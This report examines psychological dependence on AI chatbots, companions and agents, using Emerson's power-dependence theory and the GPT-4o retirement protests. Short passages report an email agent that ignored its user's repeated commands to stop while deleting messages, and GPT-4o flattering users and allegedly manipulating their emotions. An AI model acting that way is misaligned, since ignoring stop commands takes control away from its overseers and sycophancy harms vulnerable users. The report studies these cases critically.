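# Psychological dependence on AI systems, and how it differs from owning them

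## Ownership, control and dependence

Psychological dependence on an AI system is reliance on it, for thinking, deciding or comfort, that a person would find hard to give up. People come to depend in this way on chatbots that answer questions and draft documents, on companion apps built for long personal conversations, and on agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or sorting email for a user. Few of these people own the system they use. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and the company that trained the model often keeps the weights to itself and sells access. Subscribers get a licence to use the system on the company's terms.

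Discussions of dependence on AI tend to conflate three questions: who legally owns the system, who can change or stop it, and who would struggle without it. Ownership here means legal title to a system or its weights. Control means the practical ability to change, override or stop the system, whoever owns it. Dependence is reliance that would be hard to give up, because a person cares a lot about what the system provides and has few other ways to get it, whether through their own abilities or from another source.

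One person can own a thing, another control it and a third depend on it. In a block of rented flats, for example, the landlord owns the lift, but a maintenance company holds the key to the machine room, and its engineer can shut the lift down without asking anyone. A tenant on the sixth floor who uses a wheelchair doesn't own the lift and has no control over it beyond the call button, but she misses work when the engineer shuts it down. The landlord may not hear about the shutdown until people complain.

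Something similar happened with AI in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models it owned, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) reports that the company objected to how the government had handled the matter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It did not own the models, but it had forced their owner to withdraw them against its wishes, and customers who had no say in the decision lost access for more than two weeks.

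*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes a range of control, from commercial services that the provider controls nearly totally to personalised models that run on local machines. A provider can typically decide what kinds of conversation are possible and whether the system sounds friendly or flirtatious, and it can switch the system off. But a person may also lack control over an agent that is acting for them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented failures of AI agents. In one, an agent began deleting the email of a director of alignment at Meta in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop, sent from her phone. She had the right to stop it but could not do so until she reached her computer and ended the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Wang and colleagues conclude that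 what a person can see, stop or undo depends critically on how somebody has set the agent up, and not only on the underlying model.

### Emerson's account of dependence

Ownership is a matter of law, and anyone can test control of an AI system by trying to stop it. Dependence is harder to define. The most useful account of it comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation between parties and is not a trait of one person. Saying that someone has power is therefore meaningless without saying over whom.

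Emerson argued that A depends on B when A wants something that B can help or hinder A in getting. This dependence, which he wrote as Dab, rises with A's investment in the goals that B mediates and falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. The goals can range from oil supplies to emotional support, and include rewards that A gets from the relation without consciously seeking them. Their availability depends partly on how difficult or expensive the alternatives are. An employee who could find similar work in the next street depends less on their employer than one who would have to move house for it.

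Power then follows from dependence. Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance on A's part that B could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to A's dependence on B:

Pba = Dab

The same holds in the other direction, Pab = Dba, since B will usually want something from A too. When the two dependences are equal, the relation is balanced, but each party still has power over the other, and that power is strong if they need each other badly. When the dependences are unequal, the party who needs the other less has the advantage. Because this power is potential, it may go unnoticed for years and shows only when one side asks for something the other would rather refuse.

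Emerson described dependence as "directly proportional" to investment and "inversely proportional" to availability, but he gave no formula for calculating it. He called the way the variables combine "an empirical question", and his proposition specifies only the direction of each effect. A person who loses their last alternative therefore becomes more dependent, if nothing else changes, but we cannot calculate by how much. If the same person also comes to care less about the goal, we cannot tell from the theory whether their dependence has risen or fallen.

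### A small firm and its translator

Suppose a twelve-person firm sells catering equipment to hotels in Germany, Portugal and Poland. It pays a monthly fee for an AI translator and uses it for every quotation, safety leaflet and reply to a complaint. The provider owns the model and can alter it, raise its price or retire it. The firm has a licence and controls a few small things, such as its glossary of technical terms and whether to send a given letter.

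The firm's investment is high, because most of its sales are abroad. Its alternatives are poor. The employee who used to write the German letters has retired, and a translation agency would charge five times as much and take three days over each job. On Emerson's account, both the expense and the delay make the alternative less available. The provider would hardly notice losing one subscription among many thousands. So the firm depends far more on the provider than the provider does on the firm, which gives the provider power over it. People at the firm may not realize this until the fee doubles and they pay it.

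They may then get used to paying. The owner might decide that translation had always been too cheap, or that slightly stilted Portuguese is good enough for a dishwasher manual. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for this process, in which the weaker party adjusts its values so that giving way hurts less. It brings relief but leaves the firm as exposed to the next demand as it was to the last. He distinguished it from balancing operations, which change the dependence itself. There are four, because each side has two variables that can change.

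The firm can carry out two of the four by itself. One is withdrawal, in which the weaker party comes to want less of what the stronger supplies. The firm could leave the Polish market, or write to its German buyers in English. The other is to cultivate alternative sources. It could open an account with a second provider, keep the glossary in a file that any translator can read, give a freelancer a tenth of the letters, or send somebody on a German course. Alternatives cost money to maintain, but withdrawal loses the firm some of the sales it wanted a translator for, so it will usually do better to look for alternatives first.

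The other two operations work on the provider's side of the relation, where the firm has little influence. The firm could try to make the provider value the relation more, which Emerson called giving status, perhaps by agreeing to appear in the provider's advertising. A company with thousands of customers is unlikely to change its prices for that. The other operation is to reduce the provider's alternatives, which weak parties do by forming a coalition. Emerson's example is organised labour. The firm cannot do this alone, but it could join a trade association. An association bargaining for four hundred small exporters might well persuade the provider to negotiate, because the provider could not replace them all at once.

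Dependence can also grow while the contract, price and ownership stay the same. Each year that nobody at the firm drafts a letter in German, the in-house alternative gets a little worse. Sometimes a person lets an alternative lapse because they expect the system to stay. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) imagine a visually impaired user who does not register for a programme that helps people find their way around cities because an AI assistant already helps with this. They call the result material dependence, meaning that the relationship has become hard to leave in practical terms, and argue that a developer who lets it arise takes on a duty to reduce the harm to users if the service ends.

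*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) applies much the same reasoning to hospitals. The sole supplier of an essential medical AI could force a health system to pay high prices. The paper adds that doctors who lost skills to such a system would also lose bargaining power with their hospitals. This follows from Emerson's equation, because the hospital now has another source for what the doctors used to provide and so depends on them less.

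### Where the theory stops

In Emerson's theory, A and B are actors, and each can be a person or a group. An AI provider is a group of people. It makes demands and wants its customers' money, and other people can put pressure on it. The theory therefore applies directly to the firm's dependence on the provider.

Emerson's account fits the firm's dependence on the translator only by analogy. Part of it carries over, since the firm has a great deal invested in what the software produces and few substitutes for it. But Emerson defined power by the resistance that a demand can overcome, and the translator makes no demands. The translator also doesn't depend on the firm, because it has no goals that the firm could help or hinder. Gabriel and colleagues argue similarly that AI assistants have no will or emotions of their own, so a user's anger or disappointment is no sanction against them. A companion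 app may display a plea to stay longer, but the plea serves the power of the company, whose people gain if the user stays.

Writers who borrow Emerson's theory do not always distinguish the AI from the firm that uses it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies the theory to assistants that store years of a person's plans and promises. It defines the stronger party as typically a firm that uses AI, but when it discusses dependence, the stronger party is the AI itself, which "can function without the human's memory" while the human increasingly cannot manage without the AI's. This slip matters for remedies because a firm can withhold the stored history or charge for it, and a law could forbid it to do either.

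In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar treats power over someone as a relation between individuals or groups, but he notes a rival view on which social structures can also have power over people. Someone who accepts the rival view might count a widely used AI system as part of such a structure. This would no longer be Emerson's theory, however, because no one can give status to a structure or form a coalition that deprives it of alternatives. Emerson's theory fits least well when people run a model on their own machines, since they can come to depend on a model they own, and there may be no second actor behind it.

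### Cognitive and emotional reliance

Reliance means using a system's output or company in place of one's own effort or some other source. It is cognitive when the system stands in for memory, reasoning or judgement, as the translator does. It is emotional when a person turns to the system for comfort, company or reassurance, so that losing it hurts, as some users found when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. Wang and colleagues found both kinds in their incident records, and point out that repeated conversation is enough to create emotional dependency, even if the system has no autonomy.

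People may depend on a chatbot for help with thinking without depending on it for company, and the two kinds of dependence can be measured separately. The LLM-D12, a questionnaire about dependence on large language models (the AI behind today's chatbots), has six statements for each. Its cognitive half, which its designers call instrumental, includes "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", and its relationship half includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, gave it to 386 people in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt dependent on one. The two halves shared roughly a third of their variance. A model with two separate factors fitted the answers much better than a model with one, though its fit was still mediocre by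 some of the usual measures.

*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) stresses that the questionnaire measures dependency and was never meant to detect clinical addiction, so a high score is not a diagnosis. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent. Existing scales, many of which borrow their criteria from addiction research, did not classify those 74 as dependent. The young people described constant use, a wish for efficiency and a habit of handing tasks over, and a person can find a system very hard to do without in these ways while having no cravings.

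Tran and colleagues also distinguish reliance from dependence, but draw the line slightly differently from this report. They say instrumental dependence begins when people need the system for tasks they could previously do alone. That leaves out anyone who never learned the task, such as a new recruit at the catering firm who has only ever written to Germany through the translator. Without it, the recruit would struggle at least as much as a colleague who has forgotten much of their German, so it seems better to ask what people would lose by giving up the system.

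### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Reliance is not wrong in itself, since a clerk who accepts a correct translation saves an hour. It also differs from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, so people who must use a system can rely on it without trusting it much. In the research it reviews, over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell good advice from bad and acts on the difference. This standard is demanding because a person can fail it and still be right most of the time. If an AI system translates 95 letters in 100 correctly, a clerk who approves them all unread will be right 95 times without having told good translations from bad.

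*Brainrot* (2026) uses "over-reliance" more broadly, to mean any excessive delegation to AI that comes at the expense of a person's own capabilities. By that definition, someone could over-rely on a system that never made a mistake. Here, the term covers both accepting wrong output and delegating where one should not.

Neither sense applies easily to emotional reliance. A clerk who passes a bad translation has accepted an error, but an hour of comfort from a chatbot is neither correct nor incorrect. Because a limit based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, look at the character of the reliance. They call it excessive when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or erodes the person's autonomy, and they keep over-reliance separate from harm. In 114 conversations donated by users of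 two companion apps, they found behaviour relevant to over-reliance in 63.2 per cent and visible harm in 10.5 per cent. The donors were volunteers, so the percentages are no guide to users at large, but they show why it would be a mistake to treat the behaviour as proof of harm.

### Complacency, bias, offloading and deskilling

Four more terms recur in this field, some of them decades older than chatbots. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than the task requires because the system usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three signs of it: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and performs worse as a result. At the catering firm, an example would be the manager who stopped rereading safety leaflets after a year without a mistake.

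People show automation bias when they let an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, replace their own search for evidence. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes automation bias and complacency as related causes of the same misuse, both involving a lapse of attention. Roughly, complacency affects how often people check, while bias affects what they accept as evidence.

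Cognitive offloading is deliberately handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list. The term implies no criticism. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that surveys showing that heavy AI users offload more do not prove that these users have lost an ability.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes people who never develop the skill in the first place. Both problems should be measured by unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the system. Results achieved with the system are no substitute because, as *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns, a person and a system may do better together while the person gets worse alone. To find out whether anyone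 in its office can still write a letter in German, the catering firm would have to ask staff to write one without the translator.

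## Users who lost GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and replaced it with GPT-5 without warning users. Some had built their working day around the older model, and others had come to treat it as a friend or partner. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. In one post, which drew 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the switch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back and conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model people depended on for their work.

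The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. A person who paid for GPT-4o because it comforted them might therefore get another model's reply when they wanted comfort. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats this switching as part of the same dispute.

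On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered much of what users had missed, including adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The retirement went ahead on schedule. According to its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI moved old conversations to newer models and let business customers keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Developers could still use versions of the model through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

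OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.1% represented. Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. If 300 million of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would be 300,000 people. Campaigners objected to the percentage itself. In one petition, described in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, they argued that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months. Anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and free users could not choose it at all.

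The objection is fair, since the number of people who choose a model depends on who is allowed to choose it and how easy it is to do so. The figure still shows that nearly everyone on ChatGPT went without GPT-4o on a given day. In Emerson's terms, it is evidence of how little OpenAI depended on the users who still chose the model, but it doesn't measure how much they depended on OpenAI.

Users had grieved for chatbots before they lost GPT-4o. In 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play features, and many users took the change as the death of their companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts this and the closure of Soulmate, another companion app, which users described variously as a deletion, a departure or a death. Both apps sold companionship, whereas GPT-4o was one model in a general-purpose service that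 continued without it.

### What users had under OpenAI's terms

OpenAI owned GPT-4o and could change or withdraw it, while customers had permission to use it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026 for users outside Europe, allow customers to "access and use" its services but not to copy them or try to extract the underlying models. OpenAI and its affiliates keep all rights in the services.

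Users have much stronger rights in the text of their conversations. They keep whatever rights they had in what they type and, as far as the law permits, own the system's replies. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year therefore owned its replies but had no right to receive more. Users also may not use the replies to develop models that compete with OpenAI.

The terms also allow OpenAI to change its services as it develops them. If it discontinues them, it must give advance notice and refund anything prepaid and unused. But the terms define "services" as ChatGPT and the company's other products, and ChatGPT did not close, so a subscriber who lost one model would struggle to claim a refund under that clause. OpenAI also promises 30 days' notice of harmful changes, but outside Europe this covers only changes to the terms themselves, and OpenAI can retire a model without changing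 the terms. If a user did win a claim, OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous twelve months, unless local law forbids the cap.

European users are in a slightly better position. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI does not promise its services "forever or in their current form", but it does promise 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" the user. This promise appears under a heading that mentions changes to the services as well as to the terms. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice. The terms do not define "materially adversely impact". A European subscriber could argue that the notice was too short, and OpenAI could answer that replacing one model among several does no material harm. European consumers also keep any statutory rights they have, because a contract cannot remove them.

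Users were legally free to cancel at any time, so it wasn't the contract that made leaving hard for some of them.

### The protesters and their reasons

Lai studied the first wave of protest by collecting 1,482 unique public English-language posts from X, including replies, that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten codes from them and checked every post against each code. About 27% of the posts (402) expressed relational attachment, in which the user treats the model as a companion. About 13% (192) expressed instrumental dependency, which Lai illustrates with users who had built the model into their work, and 6% expressed both. More than half the posts fitted none of the ten codes.

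Lai's appendix counts only 55 posts that mentioned productivity or automation, and one that showed over-reliance in making decisions. Most of the 192 posts classed as instrumental dependency seem to come from a code called "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated and understood. That is closer to emotional reliance than to a disrupted workflow. Another count shows that 489 posts, a third of the sample, treated the model as more than a tool or expected emotional understanding from it. This is more than the total for relational attachment, so Lai's 27% must leave many of them out. The two headline figures probably understate how much the protest was about companionship rather than work.

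Lai also suspected that unhappy users had turned to collective protest because OpenAI had given them no choice. To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to find posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that mentioned rights, consent or control. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. The language of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that the denial of choice was a catalyst that turned individual grievances into a collective protest about rights.

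This account is plausible because users overruled by a company share a complaint, whereas missing a companion is a private sorrow. But the data do not establish it. Every post in the sample carried the campaign's hashtag, so we cannot compare protesters with aggrieved users who stayed out, or tell what made people join. The two word lists also cover very similar ideas. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of lost choice and "consent" as an example of rights language, so part of the association may come from measuring the same complaint twice. Lai calls the result an association and treats the jump among the 31 posts as suggestive.

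We also can't use a sample of protesters to estimate how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users. The 27% is a share of posts, not people, and the ten busiest of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts. These people had chosen to post in public, where a vivid account of grief is likely to get more attention than mild annoyance. The sample leaves out users who barely noticed the move to GPT-5 and so had no reason to use the hashtag, and it may leave out some who took the loss very badly but told nobody. To estimate how often people become attached, researchers have to recruit users before anyone knows which of them will become attached, as some have done in month-long trials.

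Wu followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and gathered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, coded the posts, and the reliability checks so far cover only the reasons people gave, in a sample of 200 posts. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. These reasons are close to the two parts of Emerson's account of dependence, a large investment and a lack of alternatives. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could code were mainly about alternatives.

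Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, even though users had two weeks' notice then and none in August. The campaign was better organised by February, which may explain some of the increase, but the notice clearly did not satisfy the campaigners. Many wanted more than the model's return. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% asked it to restore or maintain access.

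### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Protesters often said that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 conversations written by a clinical psychologist. Each had ten messages from a user who was lonely, distressed or otherwise emotionally involved. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies, and an AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Empathy scores averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

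Two other scores did change. Crisis detection, or how well a model recognised that the user was in danger, rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. Advice safety, or how well a model avoids harmful advice and leaves professional matters to professionals, fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman were most concerned by the result from a script in which a 17-year-old reveals a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average crisis detection score fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

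The empathy result has several limitations. The median score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for a difference to show. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and no human raters checked its scores. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model in its family, while OpenAI said that most use had moved to GPT-5.2. Still, the test would probably have detected a collapse in empathy like the one some protesters described.

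Keeman and Keeman think variability explains users' reaction to losing GPT-4o. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people remember the best moments better than the average ones. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable movement. They reply that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, so the public never saw it at its best. However, ChatGPT users could also talk to o4-mini until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman also report significant differences in how much the models varied on crisis detection and reliability, but not on empathy.

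A simpler explanation is that the test measured how each model responds to a stranger. Every script began with the same neutral instructions and no history, whereas an attached user had months of history with one model and often a character that had developed through it. One of the protesters in Lai's sample had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another model could match GPT-4o's empathy score and still not replace Rui for that user.

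Some users may also have missed being agreed with. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and an equally attentive model that flattered less could easily seem cold. Others missed its tone of voice, which an empathy score may not measure. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The evidence fits the loss of a particular companion with a familiar manner better than a general decline in empathy.

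### How stored memory makes leaving harder

A chatbot becomes familiar partly through the record it keeps. If a woman spends twenty minutes a day for a year telling a chatbot about her mother's illness, a quarrel with her brother and the novel she is writing, she will have talked to it for about 120 hours. If the system can draw on those conversations, she doesn't have to explain again who anyone is. With a rival service, even one just as good in every other way, she would have to start from the beginning. Her current service fits her better each month, so leaving it becomes harder.

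Dorri and Zwick point out that this history differs from an ordinary trade secret because the user was present for all of it. She has forgotten most of what she said and cannot reconstruct it without the provider's records. Wu argues from earlier research on online platforms that people who cannot take their data with them have less bargaining power when the provider raises its price or changes the service.

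Owning the text helps her only a little. She can save a copy of all 120 hours of conversation, but the file won't comfort her until some system reads it and responds in the way she is used to. That way of responding depends on the model's weights, which belong to OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to make their own replacements.

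When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who stayed with ChatGPT lost the model but kept their old conversations, which they could continue with a newer model. Users who left for a rival risked losing the usable record of those conversations as well. The record therefore gave OpenAI a way to keep users even after it withdrew the model they were attached to.

This may be one reason so few posts discussed moving elsewhere. Lai suggests another reason, that users believed their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship". In the Soulmate case, by contrast, people who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on other services. Neither Lai nor Wu measured how much memory contributed, which would require comparing how often users with long and short histories left.

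### The arguments over retirement

The strongest reason to retire GPT-4o was its possible danger to some of the people who loved it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model praise almost anything users said, even plainly dangerous decisions, and withdrew the update within days. 量子位 reports that families began to sue the company that August, and that seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that the model's validating replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

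These are allegations, and a court would have to decide what part the model played in each case. But Keeman and Keeman's results on crisis detection are consistent with them. If a company had evidence that its older model was more likely to miss a teenager's disclosure of self-harm, it would have good reason to move people to a newer one, though it would also have to monitor how readily the newer one gives advice.

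VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a critic of the campaign who argued that the protest was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement. But people would also protest losing something that had helped them, so the protest doesn't show whether their attachment was harmful or beneficial. To judge that, we would need to know how the users' lives went while they had the model and after they lost it.

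Safety also seems unlikely to have been OpenAI's main motive. According to the OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote, the lawsuits prompted the retirement, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. The company had restored GPT-4o to paying customers in August, and it kept supplying versions of the model to developers after February. OpenAI said that retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. That is a reasonable aim for a company, and its contract had never promised to keep GPT-4o.

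The users have a better case about how OpenAI withdrew the model. Altman had already admitted that the sudden removal in August was a mistake, and Platformer had argued at the time that people should get at least several months to move from one model to another. ChatGPT users, including those who confided in GPT-4o every night, then got 15 days' notice. Developers who used the version called chatgpt-4o-latest got three months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and by October 2026 OpenAI was giving developers six months' notice for several other models.

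OpenAI could have given users longer notice, since it was still running versions of GPT-4o for developers. But a longer notice period would also have meant more exposure for anyone the model was harming. That risk is a reason for more safeguards during the notice period, perhaps including help for struggling users, but it hardly justifies giving everyone only 15 days, especially when OpenAI had not given safety as its reason.

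After the retirement, the campaign gradually reduced its demands. About thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 28 February. By October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition to keep the model available, but a coalition of campaigners was now asking OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Such a promise would not give anyone their companion back, because somebody would still have to run the model, but it would keep that possible. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded.

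## Running one's own copy of a system

Some GPT-4o users tried to keep the model without OpenAI's consent, although OpenAI kept the weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in the days before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, these users were setting up versions on their own computers through OpenAI's API and using the original to help train the replacements.

### How people rebuilt GPT-4o

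A home-made chatbot of this kind is a program that keeps a file of instructions and memories. When the user types a message, the program sends it to OpenAI with the instructions, some of the memories and the recent conversation. OpenAI's servers run the model and return a reply. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, had predicted "a small but determined rush" to websites that work the same way.

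Users gained control over what the companion remembered and could ask for a particular dated version of GPT-4o, whereas ChatGPT had been switching models in the middle of emotional conversations. But Wu notes that OpenAI removed the version they knew from the API on 17 February, four days after it left ChatGPT, and never kept a dated copy. The newest dated version came from November 2024, so anyone who rebuilt a companion after mid-February was using an older model than the one they missed. This may be why campaigners later asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version in particular, as 量子位 reports.

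OpenAI will also shut down the last two of the older versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Any version that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) will stop working the same day. Someone who rebuilt GPT-4o through the API in February 2026 will have kept it for eleven months.

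Other people moved their companions to a rival company. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview and survey study, describes users who copied their instructions and memory logs from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Le Chat. One said her companion on Grok still said the same things, "maybe a little less poetic". These users still had no control over the model. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) reports that one popular guide recommended Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had promised to keep available only until 24 November 2026.

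In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, O'Farrell describes a woman who calls herself Rae and who wanted to keep Barry, the companion she had found in ChatGPT. Rae tried Claude and Le Chat before building her own service, StillUs, getting up at two in the morning to work on it while her children slept. She described it as "something that they can't touch". O'Farrell does not say whose model produces Barry's replies or who runs it, so the reader can't tell whether Rae is right. If she rents the model, its provider can still withdraw it.

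Rae has also opened StillUs to other people, who now depend on her. Her website promises a companion that "isn't going anywhere", which is hard for one person to guarantee. Other small developers have more obviously commercial motives. When Character.AI, a large companion service, stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found small developers recruiting those teenagers on Reddit, including one who said he was "totally trying to capitalise on" the ban.

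The most independent replacement was a companion called Luca. *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch* describes how Luca's builder exported 16,050 conversations from ChatGPT and used them to fine-tune Gemma 4 31B, a model that Google lets people download. Fine-tuning on old conversations adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to reply as GPT-4o did at the same point in a conversation. Luca now runs on the builder's own PC, so neither OpenAI nor Google can switch it off.

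The builder writes that Luca "came back 100%", but the builder badly wanted Luca back, and a blind comparison of replies from both models would be a fairer test. The method also requires some technical skill and a powerful computer. PC Gamer warned in February that running a model at home took heavy hardware and limited how much of a conversation the model could use at once. The hardware requirement is becoming easier to meet, however. By November, Willison was running a model with 27 billion parameters, nearly as many as Luca has, on a laptop.

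### What a downloaded copy changes

Luca's builder owns the PC and has a copy of Gemma's weights, but probably doesn't have legal title to the model. People who download a model usually get a licence, much as someone who buys a novel owns the book but not the copyright. A generous licence makes the difference small in practice. The campaigners wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and share what it covers. From here on, "owner" includes a person with a permanent copy under a licence like that.

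People who run their own copy of a model no longer have to worry that a provider will withdraw it or raise its price. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that every request to a model through an API fails on its shutdown date. Owners can keep using their copy for as long as they like, provided the computer works and there is a backup. They can also keep their conversations on their own computer. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) found that companies offering romantic chatbots often claim broad rights to store intimate conversations and train models on them.

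No one can secretly alter a copy that its owner runs, which matters to people who talk to a companion every day. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that about 22% of the discussions about models included complaints that a companion's personality had drifted even though the version had not changed. An owner can rule out a hidden update, but the companion may still seem different from one week to the next, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and because the memories included with each message change.

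But if only the owner can alter the copy, the owner is also the only person who can fix its faults. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-4o was worse than a newer model at noticing that a user was in danger, and OpenAI could move its customers to newer models. If Luca has the same weakness, only its builder, who may be the user in danger, can fix it.

Owning a system doesn't change most of the owner's habits. If the catering firm installed a translator on its own computer, the staff still wouldn't practise their German, and the manager who approved safety leaflets unread would probably go on doing so. Emotional reliance can also continue after someone starts running their own copy, and building the system may even deepen it. Rae gave up sleep to save Barry, so in Emerson's terms she had more invested in Barry afterwards and no more alternatives than before.

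The influence of whoever trained the model also remains. Google's training shaped how Gemma writes, what it refuses and which opinions it treats as reasonable, and training on 16,050 conversations is unlikely to have replaced all of that. Those conversations also added some of OpenAI's influence, since Luca learned from GPT-4o's replies. If those replies flattered the user, Luca probably learned to flatter. One campaigner quoted by 量子位 compared releasing GPT-4o's weights to handing over a finished dish without the recipe. Luca's builder is in much the same position, able to adjust the model but not to find out everything that went into its training.

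This kind of influence differs from a provider's power over a subscriber. Google made its choices before the download and can't use them afterwards to demand more money or attention from Luca's builder. But those choices may still affect what the builder thinks and feels every evening.

### The tragedy of the master

The idea that someone can have complete authority over a servant and still depend on them is much older than AI. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel describes two people who fight for recognition, meaning that each wants the other to acknowledge them as a free person. One risks death and becomes the master, while the other gives in and becomes the servant. The servant works and the master enjoys the results. In Zwart's retelling in *The Art of Living with NZT and ICT* (2015), the master could never produce what he needed to live on, and the servant's tools and labour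 gradually reverse their positions.

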